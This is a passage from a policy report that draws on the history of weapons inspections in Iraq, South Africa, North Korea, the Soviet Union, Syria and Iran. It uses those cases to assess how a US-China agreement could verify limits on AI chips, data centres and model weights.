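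Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. They examine how to turn broad aims for AI governance into concrete claims that others can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and acknowledge that the available methods vary in maturity.

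How much a state has to reveal would depend partly on the verification method. People who oversee a laboratory's work may learn much more than whether it complies. A cryptographic proof could in principle confirm a single claim and disclose almost nothing else, but it would cover only the computations that the state submits. Monitoring built into chips or data centres could run continuously, though each side would have to trust the equipment.

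Shih and colleagues also call for research on verification that both countries can trust, and for consultation with public authorities and industry. This resembles the early joint testing Daley recommends. The two countries could begin with hardware set up for the purpose, so neither would have to admit the other's experts to a working data centre.

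## Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq had to admit weapons inspectors after losing the Gulf War in 1991, whereas neither the United States nor China has agreed to admit AI inspectors. For the next twelve years, other states used inspections, trade sanctions and the threat of force to keep Iraq from having chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. After the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, a team of experts, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), searched the country and questioned the officials who had run the weapons programmes. Iraq is one of the few cases in which outsiders could compare what inspectors had suspected with what the state really had.

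### The terms of the ceasefire

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, any material usable in nuclear weapons, and all related laboratories and factories. Iraq then had to surrender or destroy all of this under international supervision and accept long-term monitoring. The Council set up a special commission (UNSCOM) to inspect everything except the nuclear programme, which it left to the IAEA.

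Inspectors could visit the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM designated. Iraq had no veto, unlike the United States and China under the draft AI agreement. The ban on Iraq's exports, mainly oil, would stay in force until the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Nobody seems to have expected this to take long. The resolution allowed 45 days to draw up a plan and, once the Council had approved it, another 45 to create the commission and hand over the weapons.

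### What inspectors found and missed

Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April 1991 and sent its first declaration on 18 April, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. It declared chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes. In June, Iraqi officials blocked inspectors at two sites and removed forbidden equipment, which the IAEA later recovered.

Inspectors did best where Iraq had admitted something, because a declaration gave them places to visit and figures to check. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a survey by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, reports that UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 2,000 filled and some 10,000 empty bombs, as well as Iraq's bulk stock of mustard agent, which Iraq had put at 295 tonnes. Iraq also handed over more than 14,000 rocket warheads.

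Inspectors had no declaration of Iraq's biological programme to start from. Iraq had built its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, and produced over 27,000 litres of agent there in only two years. After the war it converted the plant to civilian production and presented it to inspectors as a civilian site until 1995. The fermenters suited both civilian and weapons production, so inspectors could not tell from them whether the site was civilian. UNSCOM relied instead on intelligence reports, supplier information, document searches and interviews. By early 1995 it had overwhelming evidence of the programme, and on 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale but still denied having put them into weapons.

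By August 1995, inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit that it had a biological weapons programme. That month, Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons industry, defected to Jordan, which led Iraq to reveal much more about the programme. Iraq blamed Kamel for the concealment and gave UNSCOM boxes of records from his chicken farm. In 1996 and 1997, Iraq made new declarations that covered bombs and missile warheads filled with biological agents.

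Inspectors missed the programme for four years, twice as long as Iraq had taken to produce a large stock. If Iraq had kept making biological weapons at Al Hakam after 1991, inspectors would probably have found out too late. Each late admission also showed that Iraq's previous declaration had been false, which gave inspectors less reason to believe the next declaration.

### Balancing the books

In July 1991, Kamel had ordered the destruction of weapons and materials that Iraq had not handed over. Iraqi staff destroyed them without inspectors present, and Iraq later said that most of the records no longer existed. It explained it had wanted to get rid of items that would complicate and prolong its dealings with UNSCOM. Inspectors then spent years trying to establish what Iraq had destroyed.

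They used material balance accounting, which is bookkeeping for weapons. For each type of item, the inspector calculates

unaccounted for = (imported + produced) − (used + verifiably destroyed + still present).

If the records are complete and honest, the result is zero. A positive result may mean that the state has hidden items, that it used or destroyed them without recording it, or that one of the other figures is wrong.

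The method works best for large objects that a state buys abroad. Iraq imported 819 Scud missiles, and UNSCOM was satisfied that it had accounted for 817. That count depended partly on Iraq's claim that it had used 14 of the missiles as targets in interception tests. UNMOVIC doubted this claim because the missiles had been valuable weapons at the time.

A small percentage error in the count of a large stockpile can leave many weapons unaccounted for. Iraq had filled about 70,000 artillery shells with chemical agents, mainly mustard, and could not account for roughly 550 mustard shells, or 0.8% of the total. In March 2003 it explained that some of its figures had been approximations. Approximation could plausibly explain a gap of this size, but the 550 shells, if they still existed, would have been useful weapons, since UNMOVIC found that mustard in such shells was still very pure after twelve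 years.

New documents could add discrepancies to Iraq's account of its weapons. An Iraqi air force paper indicated that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared, so inspectors did not know what had happened to the others. Iraq replied that the officer who compiled the paper did not have records from three airbases.

Physical remains were not much better as evidence. Iraq had melted down missile engine parts so thoroughly that nobody could count them. In early 2003, Iraqi workers digging at a firing range recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and over 250 fragments. UNMOVIC doubted that these finds would settle how many biological bombs Iraq had destroyed, partly because different versions of the bomb had identical base plates.

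A gap in the records is therefore weak evidence of a hidden stock when a state is known for poor record-keeping. Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspector puts the chance that a state has kept a forbidden stock at 50%. If it has, there is a 95% chance of a gap in its records. If it destroyed everything in a hurry and lost the records, there is an 80% chance of a gap. Finding a gap then raises the chance of a hidden stock only from 50% to 54%.

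### The missing anthrax

The most notorious gap concerned anthrax. Estimates of how much Iraq had produced before the Gulf War differed by tens of thousands of litres:

| Basis of the estimate | Litres of anthrax |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration | 8,445 |
| UNMOVIC's estimate, the declared amount plus 7,000 litres | about 15,400 |
| UNSCOM's estimate from missing growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria | 15,000 to 25,000 |
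| UNSCOM's estimate from the capacity of Iraq's equipment | 22,000 to 39,000 |

UNMOVIC tried to work out how much Iraq had actually made, while UNSCOM's figures were for what it could have made. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq possessed 7,000 litres more biological agent at the start of the war than it had declared, and thought the extra was most likely all anthrax. Iraq claimed to have stopped production at the end of 1990, but the fermenters at two plants could have made about 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of January 1991. This would have taken 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen.

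Iraq said that about 3,400 litres of anthrax had remained after it filled its weapons, and that it had destroyed this at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNSCOM found live anthrax at the disposal site, which confirmed that Iraq had dumped some there but not how much. UNMOVIC found it hard to believe that Iraq would have brought anthrax back from wartime stores to a plant that inspectors might visit any day. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres, more than Iraq had admitted making, had escaped destruction and might still exist.

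Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, put the anthrax high on his list of unresolved issues in early 2003, according to The Washington Times (2005). When US Secretary of State Colin Powell argued for war before the Security Council that February, he cited the same discrepancy and said, "This is evidence, not conjecture" (quoted in Fox News, 2015).

After the invasion, investigators found that the inspectors had been largely right about production. The Iraq Survey Group judged in *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex to its final report, that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres more biological agent than it declared. A former member of the programme said that a large quantity of growth medium listed as lost had been used to make the undeclared anthrax.

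The presumption that the anthrax still existed was almost certainly wrong. The Washington Times reported that Rihab Taha, who had run Al Hakam, told interrogators her staff had moved anthrax to a bungalow near a presidential palace in April 1991. Later that year they chemically deactivated it and dumped it on ground surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks. They said they kept quiet mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime where they had put it.

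The Iraq Survey Group saw only a "very small chance" that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003. But accounts of several dumping sites were conflicting and incomplete, so the group could not prove that Iraq had destroyed everything. Iraq's false declaration had probably concealed anthrax that no longer existed, a possibility that is easy to overlook if hidden weapons and lost paperwork seem to be the only explanations.

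### Four years without inspectors

By December 1998, the IAEA had no unresolved questions about Iraq's nuclear disarmament, but it still wanted to monitor the country. UNSCOM still had many questions about Iraq's other weapons programmes, and Iraq kept changing its answers. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public investigation, recounts that the Iraqis who had filled missile warheads with biological agents said for three years that five contained anthrax and 16 contained botulinum toxin, and that a senior Iraqi official reversed those figures in the summer of 1998.

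Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. They left in December, and American and British aircraft then bombed the country. In *Regime Strategic Intent* and the chapters that follow it, the Iraq Survey Group attributed the breakdown partly to sanctions. Saddam had first expected the sanctions to be brief, but by 1998 he no longer believed the Security Council would lift them, even though he thought he had met its demands.

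The terms of 1991 made this kind of deadlock likely. The export ban would end only when Iraq had completed every step, and Iraq could hardly complete the last ones without records, so it had little reason to cooperate further. The Council had eased the pressure in late 1996 with the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for civilian imports, but this was humanitarian relief, not a reward for disarmament. When the Council created UNMOVIC in 1999, it required a precise definition of what Iraq still had to do, partly to protect Iraq from repeated new demands.

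No UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq for almost four years. UNMOVIC later found that the chemical and biological industries had changed little in that time, but missile work had surged. The UN had allowed Iraq to develop missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, and the Iraq Survey Group thought this had kept Iraq's engineers employed and its factories largely intact. One new missile, the Al Samoud 2, flew 183 kilometres in tests. The group also found plans for ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, though none had reached production. A limit on AI training might have a similar effect, because the work it permits would keep specialists in practice.

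### The inspectors return

UNMOVIC and the IAEA resumed inspections on 27 November 2002, after the Security Council demanded a full new declaration and the United States threatened war. Iraq delivered a declaration of more than 12,000 pages on 7 December, but UNMOVIC (2003) found little significant new information in it about the banned programmes.

Access was much better than in the 1990s. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) called it unfettered and counted more than 350 inspections in the first two months. By the end, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148 sites, together almost nine a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

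Inspectors found some violations. An expert panel concluded that the Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March 2003. Inspectors and Iraqi officials also found 18 old rocket warheads made for chemical weapons. UNMOVIC reported liquid in only one of them, and it was contaminated water. Governments had supplied reports of underground factories and of laboratories mounted on trucks. Inspectors searched the underground sites they could locate, in some cases with ground-penetrating radar, and found nothing of interest. But they acknowledged that they might have missed a hidden entrance, and that Iraq could have dismantled mobile laboratories before inspectors arrived.

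Nearly a thousand inspections without a major discovery should have lowered suspicion, but how much depended on how likely inspectors were to find a real stock. If they had a 60% chance, finding none would reduce the 54% probability in the earlier example to 32%. Someone who thought they had only a 20% chance would still put the probability at 49%.

On 6 March 2003, UNMOVIC listed 29 groups of issues that were still unresolved, with steps Iraq could take on each. Inspections ended on 17 March. Staff left the next day, and the invasion began on 19 March (Blix, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, 2003). In June, Blix warned the Security Council against concluding that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for" (quoted in UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). He was right, though UNMOVIC's own presumption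 about the anthrax had come close to that mistake.

### Whether Iraq was contained

The Iraq Survey Group could go anywhere in the occupied country. Its first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found remnants of programmes, including secret laboratories, but no weapons and no evidence of continuing programmes, according to the Acronym Institute. The final report, published a year later by Kay's successor, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had "essentially destroyed" its capability in 1991. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the group still said there was a small possibility that some weapons remained. If an occupying army could not rule this out, inspectors with a few months could not have done so either.

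Iraq's weapons were therefore almost entirely gone before most of the inspections. After 1991, other states were containing Iraq's ability to make new ones. Iraq still had the scientists, the civilian factories and, in the group's judgement, a leader who wanted to rebuild once sanctions ended. In 2003, UNMOVIC saw nothing that would have prevented Iraq from producing anthrax on its pre-1991 scale. Apart from the missiles, there is little sign that Iraq used this ability to make weapons, so containment largely succeeded.

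There is less agreement about why. George Lopez and David Cortright, who co-wrote the 2003 report on inspections, credited the combination of sanctions and inspections. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, argued before the war that sanctions were eroding and that containment could not last. The Survey Group's findings partly support both views.

Sanctions limited what Iraq could import and how much it could spend on its armed forces. They also gave Saddam a reason not to start a weapons programme, because doing so might have destroyed his chances of getting them lifted. But Iraq earned more than $11 billion outside the UN's controls between the early 1990s and 2003, including over $7.5 billion through trade agreements with other governments. By the end of 1999, it was close to ending the sanctions in practice. Duelfer told a US Senate committee that without the attacks of 11 September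 2001, things would have gone very differently for the regime, according to Salon (2004).

Lopez and Cortright better explain the years up to 2003. Pollack's argument is about what would have happened afterwards, which the invasion made impossible to find out. Saddam's plans are hard to establish, since *Regime Strategic Intent* describes no written strategy for reviving the weapons and relies heavily on interviews with detainees who feared prosecution. It suggests that sanctions restrained him most while they still hurt and he could hope to end them, but by 2001 they hurt much less.

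### Why containment was not believed

Iraq had lied about its biological programme for four years, and its records did not account for all its weapons material. Inspectors had then been absent for almost four years, longer than Iraq had once needed to build a weapons plant. UNMOVIC also had to verify that nothing new existed, with no declared stocks or factories to start from. It had several "reasonably consistent" reports of mobile laboratories but no direct access to the sources, so it had little way to tell whether the reports were independent.

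Iraq could have done more to identify its chemical weapons specialists. It named fewer than 132 from the entire programme, while UNMOVIC's files listed more than 325 for a single establishment. Private interviews with these specialists might have explained more of the gaps in Iraq's account than another hundred site visits, if they felt safe enough to speak.

The evidence only partly supports the popular explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still be armed, which would fit the models of deliberate ambiguity described earlier. The motive is credible. The Survey Group reported that senior officials regarded Iran as Iraq's main enemy, that Saddam thought chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that he wanted to appear militarily strong. But wanting such weapons because of Iran is different from pretending to have them, and Iraq repeatedly told the UN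 that it had none. A bluff also doesn't explain the anthrax well, because Taha's staff were hiding their disposal site from their own rulers.

### What carries over to AI

Iraq is a single, unusual case. It had just lost a war, the Security Council could impose terms on it, and much of the world took part in the sanctions. Nobody could impose such terms on the United States or China. The case does show that outsiders can restrain a capability for years without eliminating the knowledge behind it. It also shows that successful containment may fail to reassure anyone, which can contribute to a war.

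Proving destruction would be even harder for model weights than for Iraq's biological weapons, because other copies may remain after one is deleted. Anthrax at least left traces in the soil, and Iraq's botulinum toxin would have lost its potency by 2003, but stored weights do not decay. Material balance accounting is of little use when a state can make a hundred copies of an item at almost no cost.

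Chips are more like the Scuds, since a few companies make them and they can be counted individually. But in a stock of one million H100-equivalents, a 0.8% gap, like the one for Iraq's mustard shells, would leave nearly 8,000 chips unaccounted for. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days.

Sanctions on chips would also affect far more of the economy than a ban on missile parts. Hospitals, banks and ordinary software companies use AI hardware, so a government under sanctions could point to real civilian harm. Foreign suppliers would also lose a large market. Both kinds of pressure weakened the sanctions on Iraq, as sympathy for the population grew and neighbouring countries profited from illicit trade.

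Unwitnessed destruction is the easiest of Iraq's problems to avoid. Under the draft agreement, a broken chip still counts until inspectors certify its destruction, which would give owners a reason to wait for inspectors before destroying chips. An agreement could also let states correct false declarations without penalty during an initial period. Taha's staff would still have had to fear Saddam, but a government that discovered a secret like theirs could then report it without confirming the worst suspicions about itself.

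## South Africa, North Korea, the Soviet Union, Syria and Iran compared

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its forbidden weapons and could never prove it. South Africa also dismantled weapons in secret but convinced inspectors within about two years. The table compares South Africa with four other countries that held, or may have held, more than they declared. All five cases concern nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so they are better evidence of how governments behave under inspection than of how easily inspectors could find AI hardware.

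| Case | Inspectors' access | Reason to hide or disclose | How detectable the remainder was | Threat behind inspection | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1991–1993 | Wide, including production records | The government wanted to end its isolation | Moderate: records limited how much bomb material could exist | Diplomatic pressure, no threat of force | Inspectors accepted the declaration |
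| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Declared sites only | The government wanted to keep its plutonium | Easy to see that some was missing, hard to tell how much | UN sanctions and, in 1994, US air strikes | An eight-year freeze, then a nuclear test |
| Soviet Union, 1975–1992 | None until 1991 | The government wanted the weapons and suspected the US of having them too | Low: the work resembled civilian research | Almost none | Defectors exposed the programme, but military sites stayed closed |
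| Syria, since 2013 | Limited until December 2024, wide since | The old government kept weapons for a civil war; the new one wants to be rid of them | Low: bombs and rockets in scattered stores | US air strikes, under the old government | The main stock is gone, and inspectors are still finding the rest |
| Iran, since 2002 | Wide from 2016 to 2021, very little since June 2025 | The government wanted sanctions lifted, and now fears more attacks | High for enrichment plants, low for stored uranium | Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes | Unresolved |

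### South Africa

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided, soon after taking office in 1989, to give them up. Technicians took the bombs apart before any inspector arrived. In July 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. It declared its uranium that autumn, but de Klerk did not reveal the bombs until March 1993.

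Inspectors could check the declaration because the bomb material had come from one pilot plant near Pretoria, which kept detailed operating records. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium, of which 0.7% is the isotope U-235, into a small enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste. The process destroys no U-235, so inspectors could use the same kind of bookkeeping as in Iraq, subtracting the U-235 in the waste from the U-235 fed in to find how much was in the enriched product.

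Estimates of how much enriched uranium a plant has produced are sensitive to small errors. A hypothetical plant might process 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 710 kg of U-235. If inspectors misjudged the U-235 concentration in the waste by 0.025 percentage points, their estimate of the U-235 in the product would shift by 25 kg, which the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. In South Africa, the first calculation left a gap. After more work on the records and the waste, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

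Accounting alone therefore could not rule out one hidden bomb. South Africa made up for this by inviting inspectors to any relevant site, within reason, and letting them question former staff. Its motives also made its account believable. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the government had little use for a last bomb. It also hoped to end its isolation and had much to lose if a former employee revealed one.

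The same government was less open about Project Coast, its secret chemical and biological weapons programme. Many details became public only after police arrested the programme's former head, Wouter Basson, in 1997. Openness about one forbidden programme is therefore weak evidence of openness about another. A state that fully opened its large data centres might still keep quiet about a small project in a military laboratory.

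### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under the treaty until 1992. It told the IAEA that in 1990 it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, far less than a bomb needs. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste to check this claim.

Inspectors can estimate when plutonium was separated from used fuel by measuring its americium-241. Separation removes nearly all the americium, but plutonium-241 then decays into more of it, with a half-life of about 14 years. Roughly 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 14% after three. The samples indicated several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991, where North Korea had declared one. Inspectors now knew that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium weighed grams or kilograms. US intelligence thought there might be enough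 for one or two bombs.

The answer probably lay at two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits. North Korea refused, called the sites military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how the reactor had run. The United States considered bombing the reactor site but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

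The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors, and both sides postponed the question of plutonium that was already unaccounted for. The freeze contained the plutonium for eight years, although nobody outside North Korea knew how much there was. Meanwhile, North Korea pursued uranium enrichment, and the freeze did not cover enrichment at undeclared sites. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. It still shows no interest in slowing the development of missiles and other ways to deliver its nuclear weapons, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

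The inspectors had unusually clear evidence that North Korea's declaration was false, but they could not determine how much plutonium was undeclared without a visit that North Korea could in practice refuse. AI inspectors might face the same problem if a data centre's records showed that chip-hours were missing, because the records would not show what the chips had done. Nor does anything in a file of weights date it as reliably as americium dates plutonium.

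### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. An ostensibly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, ran much of the work, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Because the convention did not provide for inspections, the Soviet Union only had to mislead foreign intelligence services, which could not tell from photographs of the buildings what the scientists inside were growing.

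The clearest outward sign of the Soviet biological weapons program was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day. Even if other states had had this proof in 1979, they could have done little under the Biological Weapons Convention, which offered consultations or a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

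Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. By then the convention had been in force for fourteen years. If the programme employed 30,000 people on average, it had accumulated some 400,000 person-years of work before a defector of his rank spoke out. The Soviet Union was an extreme case, a closed society that few people could leave, but its example suggests that large secrets may not leak quickly.

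The United States and Britain privately pressed the Soviet leadership about its biological weapons programme, and a joint US-British team visited four sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. That year Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account. He later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a similar programme until he toured their former sites in late 1991. Without inspections, each side could assume the worst about the other, and by Alibek's account this helped justify the Soviet work.

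Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but inspections never established what remains of it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit each other's biological sites. They visited some civilian sites, but the process stalled over military ones, and Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

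### Syria

Syria gave up its main chemical stock because it feared an attack. After rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country in June 2014, less than a year after the threat and during a civil war.

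The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, doubted that Syria had declared all its chemical weapons. Syria had declared weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW has reason to believe there are another 100 sites, according to AP (2026). UN News reports in *Syria* that from 2014 on, inspectors could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete. Sarin attacks in 2017 strengthened their doubts. The United States fired missiles at an air base that April and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. The convention's members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but none of these penalties led Syria to hand over the missing weapons.

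Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor promised to help find and destroy any remaining chemical weapons, but the search was still unfinished in January 2026. By then inspectors had visited 23 sites on eight trips, and Syria's delegate said they had unrestricted access. Syria may have been required to declare at least two of those sites. The remaining sites included some near Latakia, and many were dangerous because of unexploded mines, the United Nations reported in *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

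Inspectors found a large hidden stock only in May 2026, seventeen months after Assad fell. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). The search also uncovered ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. Syria had arrested 18 people in connection with the programme, including senior officers, former scientists and members of the security service that had guarded it.

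Documents and witnesses probably helped more than the right to enter buildings. By June the new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, and by late November more than 100,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition (2026). It had also arranged witness interviews. Nobody has finished comparing the documents with the suspected sites, which is a reason for caution. France told the Security Council in June that the finds were "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme.

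In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). If all of them came from the 54 found in May, 12 bombs and 25 other munitions had yet to be destroyed. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, reported further progress to the convention's members on 24 November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Early that month a team had found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

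The munitions Syria hid were a small part of its arsenal, but they were enough to attack towns. In this respect they are more like a few thousand undeclared chips than a few warheads missing from an arsenal of thousands. The search in Syria also gives a rough idea of how long inspectors may need even when the government cooperates.

### Iran

Outsiders exposed both of Iran's main enrichment sites before either had enriched any uranium. An exiled opposition group revealed Natanz in August 2002. The American, British and French leaders revealed Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, in September 2009, days after Iran had sent the IAEA a short letter about it. These are two of the best examples of timely detection in arms control. Such plants take years to build and equip, which gave outsiders more time to find them.

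Part of the dispute over Fordow was about when Iran had to declare it. The IAEA's original rule required design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived, while the modified rule requires it as soon as a state decides to build. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran has refused to apply the modified rule since February 2021 and is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive inspection agreement that does not apply it. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for data centres, and inspectors would be better served by one that requires declaration at the decision to build. If states had to declare a data centre only shortly before the chips arrived, inspectors could mistake a lawful undeclared site for a violation, or a violation for a lawful site.

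#### The 2015 agreement

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% U-235, far below the 90% typical of weapons, and to keep only a small stock of it, in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants and the production of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and uranium concentrate, so a secret plant would also have needed a secret supply of both. US officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

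The agreement contained Iran's programme while both sides kept to it. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In February 2021 Iran ended much of the extra monitoring, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the agreement. The IAEA (2025) says it then lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges, heavy water and uranium concentrate, and cannot restore it.

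Inspectors maintain continuity of knowledge by counting a stock once and then using cameras, seals and records to track what enters and leaves, so that they do not have to start again at each visit. If the cameras stop recording, inspectors can recount what is there but cannot tell from the count what has left in the meantime. If a workshop can make up to 100 centrifuges a month, up to 3,600 could be elsewhere after three years without cameras. Inspectors would have the same problem with AI chips if they lost sight of a factory, and a worse one with model weights, which can be copied.

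The agreement's enforcement also had a time limit, because the Security Council resolution behind it was due to end ten years after the agreement's adoption, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). European governments restored the UN's earlier sanctions in September 2025, a few weeks before that date. Their stated reasons were that Iran had not resumed full cooperation, entered direct talks with Washington or accounted for its uranium, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. An expiry date can thus push states to impose penalties while they still have the right to, even if waiting might produce a better result.

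#### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

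The fate of the uranium is much less certain. When the attack began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further, according to the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, or 98%, before the strikes but have verified none since. Iran could move the stock far more easily than a plant, because as solid uranium hexafluoride it would fill only about 130 litres, though its containers take up more room.

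According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived. In June 2026 Grossi described a "widespread impression" that it was still near Isfahan. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex there, where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The images also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA could not determine its purpose without a visit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

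Inspectors also have not visited Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant shortly before the war, and the IAEA had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) places the plant inside the Isfahan tunnels and names another tunnel complex, Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge programme.

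The strikes thus removed much of what inspectors could see and left them unable to account for a stock they had previously counted. An attack on declared data centres could likewise turn chips that inspectors had individually listed into a residual capability, if the owner moved the surviving chips and barred inspectors.

#### The position after the fighting of 2026

Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025 but agreed in Cairo that September on steps to resume inspections. It cancelled the Cairo agreement in November, after UN sanctions returned. Inspectors still visited nearly all the undamaged sites at least once before the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

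Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June. Under it, a final agreement would have settled what happened to the enriched uranium, in part by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published the IAEA's November report in Persian. The two sides soon disagreed about access. Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said the visits would happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

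In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. The agency had lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium as well as the 60% stock, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Inspectors had recently inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, so inspectors had missed about seventeen.

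Tabnak points out in its introduction to the report that an inability to verify is not evidence of a bomb programme. Grossi said in October that there were no signs that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition. Both facts are consistent with Iran having stopped work or continuing it elsewhere. Iran denies that it wants nuclear weapons, although the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

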